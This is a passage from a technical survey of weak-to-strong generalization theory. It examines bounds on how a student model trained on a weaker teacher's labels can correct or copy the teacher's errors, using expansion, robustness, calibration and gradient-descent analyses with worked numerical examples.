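Xu and colleagues use the ridge example to explain why a gain usually requires a large student. Adding hidden units lowers the misfit towards B(1 − γ) and brings the student closer to its posterior mean teacher. They add that a larger student does not necessarily gain more, and that the gain here approaches its minimum as the student grows. For the target with a mean square of 1, a student that also halved its learned weights would have a risk of 1.125 instead of 1.5. The theorem would not guarantee this larger gain, because its bound for this student is 2.125, which is above the teacher's risk.

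The student in this example is a linear head on fixed features, so its function class is convex. The theorem covers deep networks, but the only proof that the remainder vanishes is for this student, which already satisfies the projection theorem's convexity assumption. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sharpest results are for ridge regression, which they attribute to the limited theory of non-convex networks. They say the example extends to nonlinear networks through existing work on random features, but those networks also have convex function classes. For cross-entropy, they only conjecture a similar result.

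### Single teachers and shared errors

A developer usually has one teacher, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that teacher's student. In the example with four teachers, the average gain is 1, but the teachers that output 9 and 11 each have a student with four times the teacher's risk. The theorem would be more useful to someone who repeated the whole procedure many times and cared about the average result.

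Averaging also does not remove errors that all the teachers share. If we change the target in that example from 10 to 20, the teachers' average risk becomes 105 and the students' becomes 104. The misfit and the gain are still 1, although every model is now far from the target. Teachers with the same architecture, pretraining data or mislabelled examples are likely to share such errors.

The posterior mean teacher also can't be observed in practice, because computing it requires the probability of every possible teacher given the student. Xu and colleagues suggest using an ensemble instead. They fine-tuned several copies of the same pretrained model on separate subsets of the data and averaged their predictions. Students trained on these averages had lower test loss than students trained on a single teacher's predictions.

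An ensemble estimates the average of all the teachers, rather than the average of those that could have led to a particular student. In the example, the first average is 10 and the second is 8 or 12. The ensemble can be more accurate than the posterior mean teacher, but it still keeps the errors the teachers share. Suppose a teacher's risk of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from shared error and 0.2 from independent variation. Averaging five such teachers reduces the risk to 0.34, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.3.

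This improvement happens before anyone trains a student. A student of the ensemble could have a risk of 0.4, which is lower than each single teacher's risk but higher than the ensemble's. To show that the student improves on the labels it learned from, a developer would have to compare it with the ensemble.

### Bounds that depend only on distance

Without averaging over teachers, the triangle inequality gives a bound for any single pair of models under squared loss:

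|√risk(s) − √risk(t)| ≤ √misfit.

If the teacher's risk is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's risk is between 0.09 and 0.49. Both extremes are possible because the misfit is the same whether the student moved straight towards the target or straight away from it. If the projection theorem's assumptions hold, they restrict the direction enough that the student's risk is at most 0.21.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues give a two-sided bound for classifiers that has the same limitation, because it allows the risk to rise or fall by up to a constant times √KL(t‖s). They conclude that the student's training objective limits its improvement by reducing its disagreement with the teacher.

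Their proof has a flaw. It takes an inequality about the averages of one function under two distributions and applies it to two different functions. A more direct argument proves the theorem with a smaller constant. The difference between the two risks is the average over inputs of

Σ_j g_j ln(t_j/s_j),

where j runs over the classes. If neither model gives any class a probability below a, then |ln(t_j/s_j)| is at most |t_j − s_j|/a. Pinsker's inequality bounds |t_j − s_j| by the square root of half the KL divergence at that input. Averaging over inputs gives

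|KL(g‖s) − KL(g‖t)| ≤ (1/a)√(KL(t‖s)/2).

For a = 0.001, the constant in front of √KL(t‖s) is about 707, compared with 9,800 in the original theorem. The smaller constant is still too large for most purposes. The risk cannot exceed 6.9 when no probability is below 0.001, so the bound is informative only if the misfit is below about 0.0001.

Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, use distance for a different purpose. They start with a complex network whose error is hard to bound, distil it into a simpler network with nearly the same predictions, and use the simple network to bound the error of the original. Their argument begins with an inequality for any two classifiers f and h:

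error rate of f ≤ 2E‖f − h‖₁ + 2E[1 − h_y].

Here h_y is the probability that h gives to the true class, and ‖f − h‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The inequality holds because a classifier that makes an error gives the true class a probability of at most one half, and replacing f by h changes that probability by at most ‖f − h‖₁.

The distance does not depend on labels, so Hsu and colleagues can estimate it on a large number of artificially generated inputs. For a small ResNet, standard bounds on the difference between training and test error were around 10¹⁵, while the actual difference was around 0.1. Distillation reduced the bounds by a factor of roughly 10¹⁰, but they were still far too large to be informative.

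Since the inequality applies to any two classifiers, we can let f be the student and h the teacher. If the teacher gives the true class an average probability of 0.9 and the average distance is 0.05, the student's error rate is at most 0.3. At a distance of zero, this bound falls to 0.2, the same as the teacher's own bound. We can therefore use the inequality to show that a student is not much worse than a good teacher, but not that it is better.

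Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, measure the distance between two training processes instead of two trained models. They bound the generalisation gap, which is a model's risk minus its average loss on its own training labels. For the student, those labels come from the teacher. Their upper bound is

gap(s) ≤ gap(t) + σ√(2K),

where σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies between training runs. K is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of training data and trained model for the student and the same distribution for the teacher. It has two parts, one for the difference between the teacher's labels and the true ones, and one for the difference between the two training algorithms. A matching lower bound shows that the student's gap can be much smaller than the teacher's only if K is large.

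A small K therefore means the two gaps are similar, and a large K allows the student's gap to be better or worse. The gaps are also not risks. A student that copies a poor teacher perfectly has zero training loss, so its gap equals its entire risk.

Calculating K requires the distribution of the true labels, which the developer of a weak-to-strong student does not have. Li and He also assume that, given the same data, the teacher's training could have produced any model that the student's training produces. This assumption is reasonable when a small student learns from a large teacher, but it fails when the student learns functions its teacher cannot represent, and K can then be infinite.

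### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 70% belong to the class. Yao and colleagues measure calibration error as the average difference between the predicted probability and the frequency among inputs with that prediction, added up over the classes. They state that the student's calibration error differs from the teacher's by at most

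2√(1 − e^(−KL(t‖s))).

An example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) contradicts this bound. It has two equally common inputs, one always negative and the other always positive. A teacher that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs with that prediction are positive. If the student predicts 0.49 for the negative input and 0.51 for the positive one, the misfit is only 0.0002, so the bound allows a calibration error of at most 0.028. The student's calibration error is 0.98, because the input it gives 0.49 is always negative and the input it gives 0.51 is always positive.

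Yao and colleagues' proof mistakenly uses the true probability at each individual input instead of the frequency among inputs with the same prediction. It therefore bounds the change in the predictions' average distance from the true probabilities, which measures accuracy, not calibration.

A similar bound does hold for smooth calibration error, which Gopalan and Hu recommend partly because small changes in a model's predictions cannot alter it much. It measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average, using only weights that vary gradually with the prediction, so 0.49 and 0.51 get nearly the same weight. They prove that, for yes-or-no labels, two models' smooth calibration errors differ by at most twice the average absolute difference between their predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, this limit is at most √(2KL(t‖s)). In the example, the limit is 0.02 and the student's smooth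 calibration error is about 0.005.

Even a correct calibration bound would not show which model is more accurate. In the example, the perfectly calibrated teacher gives the same prediction for both inputs, while the student gives the correct answer the higher probability on each.

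## Bounds from how the teacher's errors are spread over the data

The distance between two models does not show which of them is right where they differ. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, get this information by assuming that the inputs the teacher mislabels lie close to inputs it labels correctly, and that the student gives similar inputs the same answer. A student that fits most of the teacher's labels then has to disagree with many of the wrong ones. The student's function class does not have to be convex or contain the target.

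These results apply to classifiers. Risk here is the error rate, the share of inputs that a model gets wrong, and misfit is the share of inputs on which the student's answer differs from the teacher's label.

### Expansion and robustness

Each input has a set of neighbours. The neighbours of a text, for example, could be its paraphrases. The theorems allow any definition of neighbour, as long as x is a neighbour of x′ whenever x′ is a neighbour of x. A student is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same answer.

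Let α be the share of labelled inputs in one true class that the teacher labels wrongly, which must be below one half. The data satisfy expansion with factor c if any set containing a share p of the correctly labelled inputs neighbours at least a share cp of the wrongly labelled ones. With c = 0.8, any half of the correctly labelled inputs must neighbour at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires this only for sets that some student in the hypothesis class could get right, and it exempts sets below a minimum share q.

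### Why a robust student corrects isolated errors

Suppose the student is robust at every input. Let a be the share of correctly labelled inputs that it gets right, and b the share of wrongly labelled inputs that it gets right.

1. If the misfit is small, the student agrees with most of the correct labels, so a is large.
2. By expansion, the correctly labelled inputs that it gets right have neighbours among at least a share ca of the wrongly labelled inputs.
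3. By robustness, the student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is correct because all these inputs belong to one class.
4. Therefore b is at least ca.

With two classes, the misfit consists of the correct labels that the student overrules and the wrong labels that it corrects. Its error consists of the correct labels that it overrules and the wrong labels that it keeps. It follows that

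error = misfit + α − 2αb.

Combining this with b ≥ ca gives Lang and colleagues' bound for a robust student:

error ≤ (misfit − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

If the student is not robust on a share u of the inputs, the numerator grows by 2c′αu.

Suppose the teacher's error is 20% and c is 0.8. A robust student must overrule at least 80% of the wrong labels if it accepts all the correct ones, so its misfit cannot be below 16%. At that misfit, the bound on its error is 4%. The bound rises to 10% at a misfit of 20%, and to 25% at a misfit of 30%, which no longer guarantees a gain. A larger misfit weakens the guarantee here, whereas it strengthens the one in the projection theorem. This is because expansion guarantees a certain number of corrections, and the bound must allow for any further disagreement being a new error.

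### Scattered and clustered errors

Suppose 16 positive film reviews form four groups of four. The reviews in a group are paraphrases of one another, and reviews in different groups are not neighbours. A student that is robust everywhere gives one answer per group. Its misfit is smallest when that answer is the one the teacher gives to most of the group.

| Wrong labels in each group | c | Teacher's error | Student's misfit | Student's error |
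|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 19% | 6% | 25% |

When the errors are scattered, three correct labels outnumber each wrong one, so the student corrects every error. When the errors fill a whole group, no wrongly labelled review has a correctly labelled neighbour, so the student copies the teacher's errors. In the last row, three wrong labels outnumber a correct one, so the student becomes less accurate than its teacher.

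The bound is exact in all three cases. With c = 0, it reduces to the misfit plus the teacher's error, a bound that holds for any two classifiers.

### Inputs the teacher does not label

Some teachers label only part of the data. For example, a keyword rule gives no label to a text that contains none of its keywords. Lang and colleagues also bound the student's error on the inputs the teacher leaves unlabelled.

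Suppose a robust student is wrong on a share p of the unlabelled inputs in a class. If these inputs expand to the correctly labelled ones, they have neighbours among at least a share cp of them. The student gets those neighbours wrong too, and each one adds to the misfit. The misfit is therefore at least (1 − α)cp, which gives

error on unlabelled inputs ≤ misfit / (c(1 − α)).

A tighter bound also assumes that the unlabelled inputs the student gets right have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Part of the misfit must then come from the student correcting the teacher's errors, and the bound becomes (misfit − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)). If the teacher's error α is 20%, the misfit is 20% and c = 0.8, the first bound is 31% and the second is 8%. Neither bound can guarantee an error below the minimum share q, and both increase if the student is not robust everywhere.

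### From co-training to deep networks

The idea goes back to co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998. Each input has two views, such as the words on a web page and the links that point to it. One model labels pages from their links, and another learns from those labels using only the words. Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two views are independent once the true class is known. The first model's errors then act like random flips in the second model's training labels, so the second model's misfit is α + (1 − 2α) × error, as in Angluin and Laird's result.

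Lang and colleagues recover this result by treating pages with the same words as neighbours. The student does not take the links as input, so it is automatically robust, and independence makes c equal to 1. Their bound becomes (misfit − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the same formula rearranged.

Independence is a very strong assumption. Balcan, Blum and Yang later replaced it with a form of expansion, but their analysis required the labels that a model was confident about to be correct. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, allowed for wrong labels. In self-training, a model learns from labels that an earlier model predicted. Wei and colleagues assume that the earlier model is wrong on less than a third of each class, and that any set of inputs no larger than its share of errors has a neighbourhood more than three times as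 large. Their student minimises a weighted sum of its misfit and the share of inputs at which a small change alters its answer. They prove that

student's error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × teacher's error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ,

where c is now the factor by which sets grow, and μ is the share of inputs that a small change can turn into a member of another class. With c = 6, a teacher's error of 10% and μ = 0.5%, the student's error is at most 5.2%.

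Both proofs use only the student's answers. They do not average functions or take derivatives with respect to weights, so they apply to a student with any architecture, even a deep network with all its layers trained. The architecture matters only through the student's misfit and robustness, and through the sets of inputs that the student could get right or wrong.

The teacher can label as many new inputs as the developer wants, so the developer can measure the overall misfit directly without bounding the network's complexity. However, the theorem of Lang and colleagues applies to one true class at a time, and sorting inputs by class requires true labels.

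### Measurements on images and film reviews

Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. The images in any finite sample are too far apart to be neighbours, but with a generator they could search among all the images it can produce. Their classifier misclassified 6.3% of the images. For 20% of the images they tried, the search found a nearby misclassified image that looked very similar. The set of errors therefore had a neighbourhood about three times its own size.

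A new model trained on the classifier's labels, with a penalty for changing its prediction when an image is slightly altered, reached 95.7% accuracy. It corrected 67% of the misclassified neighbours that were not almost identical to the original image, and more often corrected neighbours closer to the original. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the theorem requires expansion for every sufficiently small set, and the search tested only the full set of errors.

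Lang and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb. Their teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise abstained, so it labelled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on frozen features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 generated neighbours, and a classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that changed the class. The table gives the worst results from five training runs.

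| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured c, labelled reviews | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Misfit | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student's error, labelled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on student's error, unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error, unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The bound correctly indicated a gain on labelled negative reviews but did not guarantee one on positive reviews. The student also did slightly better than its teacher on positive reviews, with an average error of 31% over the five runs, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The student's overall accuracy was 82% when trained on the teacher's labels and 89% when trained on true labels.

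A second student, which used only word counts, learned the two keywords and copied the teacher exactly. Overall, it was no better than guessing. Both students learned from the same labels, so the difference came from their features.

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion from wrongly labelled inputs to correctly labelled ones, the direction that Wei and colleagues' approach requires. For positive reviews the expansion factor was 0.32. A version of Wei and colleagues' bound restated in the same terms requires a factor above 0.49, so it did not apply.

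The close match between the bounds and the errors is less conclusive than it looks. Lang and colleagues left out the term for inputs at which the student is not robust. If the student were not robust on about a quarter of the labelled negative reviews, including that term would remove the guaranteed gain on those reviews. This is possible, because the student counts as non-robust at a review if its answer changes on even one paraphrase. One more percentage point of measured misfit would also raise the bound for unlabelled negative reviews by nearly 30 points.

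### Why the assumptions are hard to verify

The factor c depends on the set of inputs that expands least, but no efficient method is known for finding that set, because checking every possible set exactly is coNP-complete. Lang and colleagues instead used the smallest expansion among the sets produced by their five trained students. Some other set might expand less, so their estimates of c may be too high and their bounds too low.

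They also prove that a finite sample can be enough to estimate c, and so to check the bound's main assumption, if we ignore the computation the search requires. The sampling error is roughly √(V/n), where n is the number of sampled inputs and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the student's class can label in every possible way. For a linear head, V is about the number of features. For a deep network that can fit random labels, V is so large that this guarantee is of little use, even though the error bound itself does not depend on the network's complexity.

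The definition of a neighbour also involves a trade-off. If each input's only neighbour is itself, every student is robust but there is no expansion. Larger neighbourhoods increase expansion, but the student must give the same answer to more varied inputs, some of which may belong to another class.

Expansion also requires the teacher to be inconsistent, because two neighbours in the same class must have received different labels if only one label is correct. This can be partly tested without true labels. If a teacher's answer almost never changes when a text is paraphrased, its errors have few correctly labelled neighbours. Errors from keyword rules are easy to correct through their neighbours because a paraphrase can remove the keyword. A small language model that misinterprets a question would probably misinterpret many paraphrases of it too, and its errors would then fill whole clusters.

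The other assumption is that training produces a robust student. In the example with scattered errors, a student that memorised all 16 labels would have a misfit of zero and the same 25% error as its teacher. It would not be robust at any review, so the theorem would not apply. Minimising the misfit favours this student over the one that corrects every error. These theorems do not address whether gradient descent corrects wrong labels before it memorises them.

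A developer can encourage robustness by penalising inconsistent answers. Wei and colleagues tried this on six pairs of image datasets, where a classifier trained on the first dataset labelled the second. Adding the penalty when training on those labels improved accuracy on all six pairs, by 0.3 to 19 percentage points. These were mostly single runs, but they show that ordinary training left room for more robustness.

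Lang and colleagues weaken the requirement by letting the student give an input and a small share η of its neighbours different answers. If a student gives a different answer to 1% of neighbours on average, then at most 10% of inputs have more than 10% of neighbours with a different answer. The data must then satisfy a stronger form of expansion, in which neighbourhoods remain large after we remove a share η of the links between inputs. The weaker requirement is more realistic for students trained without a special penalty, but the theorem still assumes they are robust.

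### Easy and hard patterns

A student may be able to correct a cluster of wrong labels if it recognises a connection between that cluster and correctly labelled inputs. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) describe such a connection in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They divide inputs into those with an easy pattern, which both teacher and student can use, those with a hard pattern, which only the student can use, and those with both.

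For example, a negative review might contain the word "awful", a sarcastic compliment, or both. A teacher that relies on "awful" correctly labels the reviews that contain both. The student can learn to recognise sarcasm from these reviews, and then correct the teacher's errors on reviews that contain only sarcasm.

Shin and colleagues adapt Lang and colleagues' theorem to this case. Let ε be the teacher's error on inputs with only the hard pattern. For a robust student,

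error on hard-only inputs ≤ misfit there + ε − 2cε(1 − k),

where k is the misfit on correctly labelled inputs with both patterns, and c measures expansion from those inputs to the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. If ε is 40%, c is 0.8, k is 5% and the misfit on hard-only inputs is 35%, the student's error there is at most 14%. The theorem still assumes expansion and robustness. The share of inputs with both patterns, which Shin and colleagues call the overlap density, does not appear in the bound directly. It matters for whether the student sees enough examples to learn the hard pattern.

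To test the effect of overlap density, they trained linear heads on Llama3 8B with labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, using 19 language datasets. They treated inputs on which the teacher had low confidence as hard-only. Of the remaining inputs, they treated those whose features resembled the hard-only ones as containing both patterns. They then varied the share of inputs with both patterns in the training data. They ran similar tests on nine datasets with a four-layer network as the student and a combination of simple rules as the teacher.

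Students generally improved as the share of overlapping inputs increased. Some did worse than their teachers when there were few overlapping inputs, and some came close to students trained on true labels when there were many. But raising the share also removed inputs on which the teacher had low confidence, so cleaner labels may explain part of the improvement. A synthetic experiment avoided this problem by adding overlapping inputs to a fixed number of easy-only and hard-only ones. Most of the gain was on hard-only inputs, as the theory predicts. On easy-only inputs, the student at first did worse than its teacher.

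*DC-W2S* (2026) applies related ideas to models that score individual steps of biological reasoning. Its training objective encourages robustness, meaning that the model scores neighbouring steps alike. One of its theorems bounds the loss on new data when an adversary can replace each step with its worst neighbour, and the bound's complexity term is no larger than the usual one for the class of robust functions. But the theorem measures this loss against the weak labels, so a low loss does not by itself mean that the student has corrected its teacher's errors.

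## Networks whose hidden layers are trained

Expansion and robustness explain why a student that corrects its teacher's isolated errors can be accurate, but not why gradient descent would produce such a student. Explaining that requires a theorem about the training itself. Most such theorems assume fixed hidden layers, including recent ones by Zeinalpour and Najafi and in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. A few papers let gradient descent change a hidden layer, which makes the training objective non-convex. Each covers one small network and one kind of artificial data.

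### Easy signals, hard signals and noise

Oh and colleagues study two-class classification of inputs that consist of three patches in random order. Two patches contain signals that depend on the class, and the third contains only Gaussian noise. Each class has one easy signal μ and one hard signal ν, which can appear as ν or −ν. In a photo of a dog, for example, the face might be an easy signal, the tail a hard one and the grass noise. A share p_e of the inputs contain only easy signals, p_h only hard signals, and p_b one of each.

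The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which multiplies every patch by the same weight vector w and adds up the results. The contributions of ν and −ν to this sum are equal and opposite, so the teacher classifies only half of the hard-only inputs correctly. Its error rate is at least p_h/2, and Oh and colleagues prove that training on true labels brings the error rate close to this bound.

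The student has two sets of m filters, one for each class. Each filter multiplies every patch by its weight vector and applies a ReLU. The student's score is the average output of one set minus that of the other. Training starts from small random filters and keeps the output weights fixed. One filter that responds to ν and another that responds to −ν can together detect the hard signal with either sign, so the student can represent a perfect classifier. The single ReLU unit in the two-input example could respond to only one side, which depended on its starting point. With many filters, some start on each side and learn the signal with that sign.

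The student trains with logistic loss on the teacher's yes-or-no answers. It learns the hard signal mainly from inputs that contain both the easy and the hard signal, which the teacher labels correctly by recognising the easy one. Shin and colleagues described this overlap. On inputs with only the hard signal, the teacher's labels are essentially random, so their effects on the student roughly cancel at first. The theorem requires inputs with both signals to outnumber hard-only inputs by a large constant factor.

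### Memorising wrong labels with little data

A student can fit a wrong label by memorising that input's noise patch. When data is scarce, the noise dominates training and the student eventually fits every label this way. Its accuracy on new inputs then depends on whether it has also learned enough of the hard signal.

A rough calculation shows where the boundary lies. Let n be the number of teacher labels, d the dimension of a patch and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. If every input contributes about equally to a filter, the np_b inputs with both signals give the filter a response to ν proportional to np_b‖ν‖². The n memorised noise patches give it a random response to a new noise patch, of typical size σ²√(nd). The square of the ratio between the two responses is

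np_b²‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d).

In Oh and colleagues' theorem, if this quantity is above a certain constant, the student's error is far below the teacher's, which is called benign overfitting. If it is below another constant, the student's error is at least 0.12p_h, which they call harmful overfitting. That bound is only about a quarter of the teacher's error, so the theorem does not rule out the student improving on the teacher.

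Their simulations used σ = 0.1, ‖ν‖ = 0.35, d = 2,000 and p_b = p_h = 0.3. The teacher was right on 85.1% of new inputs, as we would expect if it guessed on 30% of them. With 75 teacher labels, the quantity above is about 0.5, and the student did about as well as its teacher. With 2,000 labels, it is about 13.5, and the student beat its teacher. Both students had zero misfit on their training labels, so the misfit could not show which one had improved on its teacher.

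The simulations do not meet all the conditions of the theorem. The theorem requires the dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples used to train the teacher, but the teacher was trained on 5,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The behaviour may therefore also occur under conditions that the proof does not cover.

### Correcting labels early and forgetting later

With more teacher labels, the student learns the signals faster than it memorises the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that gradient descent then reaches a point, before it memorises the wrong labels, at which the student predicts the true label of every training input, including those its teacher mislabelled. At that point, the student also has very low error on new inputs. It disagrees with its teacher on exactly the training inputs the teacher mislabelled, so the training misfit equals the share of wrong labels.

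Training for longer can undo the correction. Each example's influence on a gradient step is 1/(1 + e^a), where a is the student's score in favour of the teacher's label for that example. Examples where the student disagrees with the teacher therefore have much more influence than those it already fits well, which have little.

Suppose there are 90 inputs with both signals, all labelled correctly, and 20 hard-only inputs, 10 of them mislabelled. At the start, every score is near zero and every influence is ½, so the net push towards learning the hard signal is (90 + 10 − 10)/2 = 45. Suppose the score for the true class later reaches 6 on inputs with both signals and 2 on hard-only inputs. The 90 inputs then contribute 0.2 in total, the 10 correctly labelled hard-only inputs contribute 1.2, and the 10 mislabelled ones contribute −8.8. The net push is now −7.4, so the student starts to unlearn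 the hard signal.

Oh and colleagues suggest that this kind of imbalance causes the damage but do not prove it. In their simulation with 20,000 teacher labels, the student's accuracy on new inputs became nearly perfect, then declined as training continued. In other runs it ended at or below the teacher's level. Early stopping helped the random-feature students by keeping them from learning their teacher's errors, whereas this student learns the right signal and then loses it.

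They also tested networks on altered images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard, replaced the borders with noise, and joined pairs of images whose digits were both even or both odd. The networks had to tell even pairs from odd ones. The teacher had one hidden layer, the student had three convolutional layers, and both trained for 300 passes through the data.

| Teacher labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
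|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students that train to the end. But each gain is an average over five runs, and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points across runs. Only the gain at 1,000 labels is clearly larger than chance variation would produce. Zeinalpour and Najafi found a similar pattern with fixed features.

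### A student that knows roughly where to look

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, whereas students in weak-to-strong experiments are pretrained. Moniri and Hassani analyse a student that has already learned the hard part of its target. They prove that after one gradient step, its first-layer weights are aligned with both the hard part and the easy part. Their theorem does not bound the student's risk, and they note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard part.

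Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze training over many gradient steps and assume less prior knowledge. Their student is a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. The true reward is a sum of parts, one per task, and each part depends on a single direction θ of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. The teacher is a small two-layer network that has learned the part for one target task. The student is a larger two-layer network whose neurons are already grouped by task. For each task, pretraining has identified a subspace that contains θ, but not θ itself. The subspace has s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d.

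The student's neurons for the target task start in random directions within that subspace. A neuron's initial alignment z, the cosine of its angle with θ, is typically about 1/√s. Nearly all the training inputs also lie in the subspace, because the student generates them itself and they stay on the task's topic. Awano and Suzuki prove that after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a constant fraction of these neurons are almost aligned with θ.

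The alignment grows in three phases:

1. It rises from about 1/√s until it no longer depends strongly on s.
2. It rises further until it is close to 1.
3. With a smaller step size, the remaining components outside the subspace shrink.

The first phase is usually the slowest. For the fourth-degree polynomial in their simulations, training on the raw labels increases z at a rate proportional to z³, which is tiny when z is small. Awano and Suzuki instead train on y·e^y, where y is the teacher's output, limited to a small range. The series for y·e^y includes a y² term, which increases z at a rate proportional to z. With s = 128 and z = 1/√s, that rate is 128 times higher, apart from constant factors.

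The proof requires two quantities to be at most of order 1/√s: the teacher's average error on the target task, relative to the size of that part of the reward, and the misalignment of the teacher's neurons. This limit is about 0.09 for s = 128 and 0.03 for s = 1,000, again up to constants. The theorem's bound on the student's misalignment is never smaller than the teacher's misalignment, so the theorem does not show that the student outperforms the teacher on the target task.

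The student has an advantage over the teacher because it can still perform the other tasks, which the teacher never learned. Awano and Suzuki prove that training barely moves the neurons for another task if they have little overlap with the target task's subspace and that task has enough neurons for its share of the reward. In a simulation with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks, suitable neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 in 10,000 steps, while the neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.0.

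Training on a teacher's labels was compared with ordinary fine-tuning on true labels for the target task. When the two tasks have similar directions, fine-tuning turns the other task's neurons towards the target direction, and they lose what they had learned. In the simulation, these neurons' alignment with the target direction reached about 0.8 within 20 million steps, before the target task's own neurons had converged. But the fine-tuned model also trained on inputs from the whole d-dimensional space and did not use the y·e^y transformation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a teacher's labels cause less forgetting than true labels would on the same inputs.

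Keeping the right directions also does not guarantee a low risk, because the theorem covers only first-layer weights. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that training the output weights on the teacher's labels would push the weights for the other tasks towards zero, since the labels contain no information about these tasks. If the student fitted its teacher completely, it would lose its advantage.

### Starting in a region that behaves as if convex

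Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use local convexity more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their target, teacher and student are each a single unit f(w·x), with the same nonlinear function f and a weight vector w of length 1. The target's weight vector is w_g and the teacher's is w_t. The inputs are Gaussian, with the greatest variance in one dominant direction. Pretraining estimates this direction by principal component analysis of unlabelled inputs. The student's weights start at that estimate, so the dominant direction must already be close to w_g.

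The function f is hard to learn from scratch because it has no linear or quadratic trend for training to pick up. From a random start in many dimensions, w is almost perpendicular to w_g. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that, from such a start, a number of examples proportional to the dimension is too few to make progress, even with true labels.

Near the target the situation is better. For a student trained on true labels, the objective is strongly convex there, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least some μ > 0. Let φ be the largest difference that the teacher's errors can make to the gradient. Within a certain region around w_g, the gradient ∇ of the student's objective on the teacher's labels satisfies

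∇·(w − w_g) ≥ μ‖w − w_g‖² − φ‖w − w_g‖.

If the left side is positive, a small enough gradient step moves the student closer to the target. The left side is positive whenever the student is more than φ/μ from the target. At smaller distances, the teacher's errors can outweigh the curvature.

Let ζ be the radius of the region. The proof allows φ to be at most μζ/2, so the part of the region where the gradient can point the wrong way extends at most halfway to the edge. With a small enough step size, the student then stays in the region with high probability. The bound on its expected squared distance from the target moves from ζ² at the start towards

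2φ²/μ² + a term proportional to the step size.

Yao and colleagues can prove this only for very small regions, with radii of 0.6, 2.7 and 6.1 degrees in three worked examples. Only the smallest radius is for a function that meets all their assumptions, a tanh with its linear part removed. The other two functions do not meet them because they have a quadratic trend. The researchers' simulations suggest that the true regions can be much wider, up to about 50 degrees. The main point of the proof is that the radius does not shrink as the dimension grows, whereas the angle between a random start and the target approaches 90 degrees.

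### Whether the pretrained student improves on its teacher

The bound says how close the student gets to the target, but a gain depends on how close the teacher is. Suppose the teacher lies in the same region. It fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient is zero at w = w_t. Putting this into the inequality gives

‖w_t − w_g‖ ≤ φ/μ.

The teacher's squared distance from the target is therefore at most φ²/μ². The bound on the student's squared distance is always at least twice that, 2φ²/μ², so it cannot show that the student is better than such a teacher.

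A teacher outside the region would be farther from the target than the student, but the limit on φ may rule out such a teacher. One example is f(z) = z³ − 3z, the function in the paper's simulations, with inputs that have no dominant direction. The true gradient is zero at the target, so the gradient from the teacher's labels there comes entirely from the teacher's errors. A direct calculation shows that the length of this gradient is at least √2μ times the teacher's distance from the target. Since φ is at most μζ/2, that distance is at most about 0.35ζ, so the teacher is well inside the region.

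The student can also reproduce its teacher exactly, because both have the form f(w·x), so any improvement over the teacher has to come from the student's initial weights and when its training stops.

In the simulations, the student's starting point seems to matter most. The teacher's alignment with the target was 0.5. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9, and so were closer to the target than the teacher before training, outperformed it, while one that started at 0.1 did not. In another simulation, with 30 training steps, the student beat its teacher only when the dominant direction had an alignment of about 0.6 or more, again above the teacher's. Training on the teacher's labels brought the successful students closer to the target at first, but with enough steps their error slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

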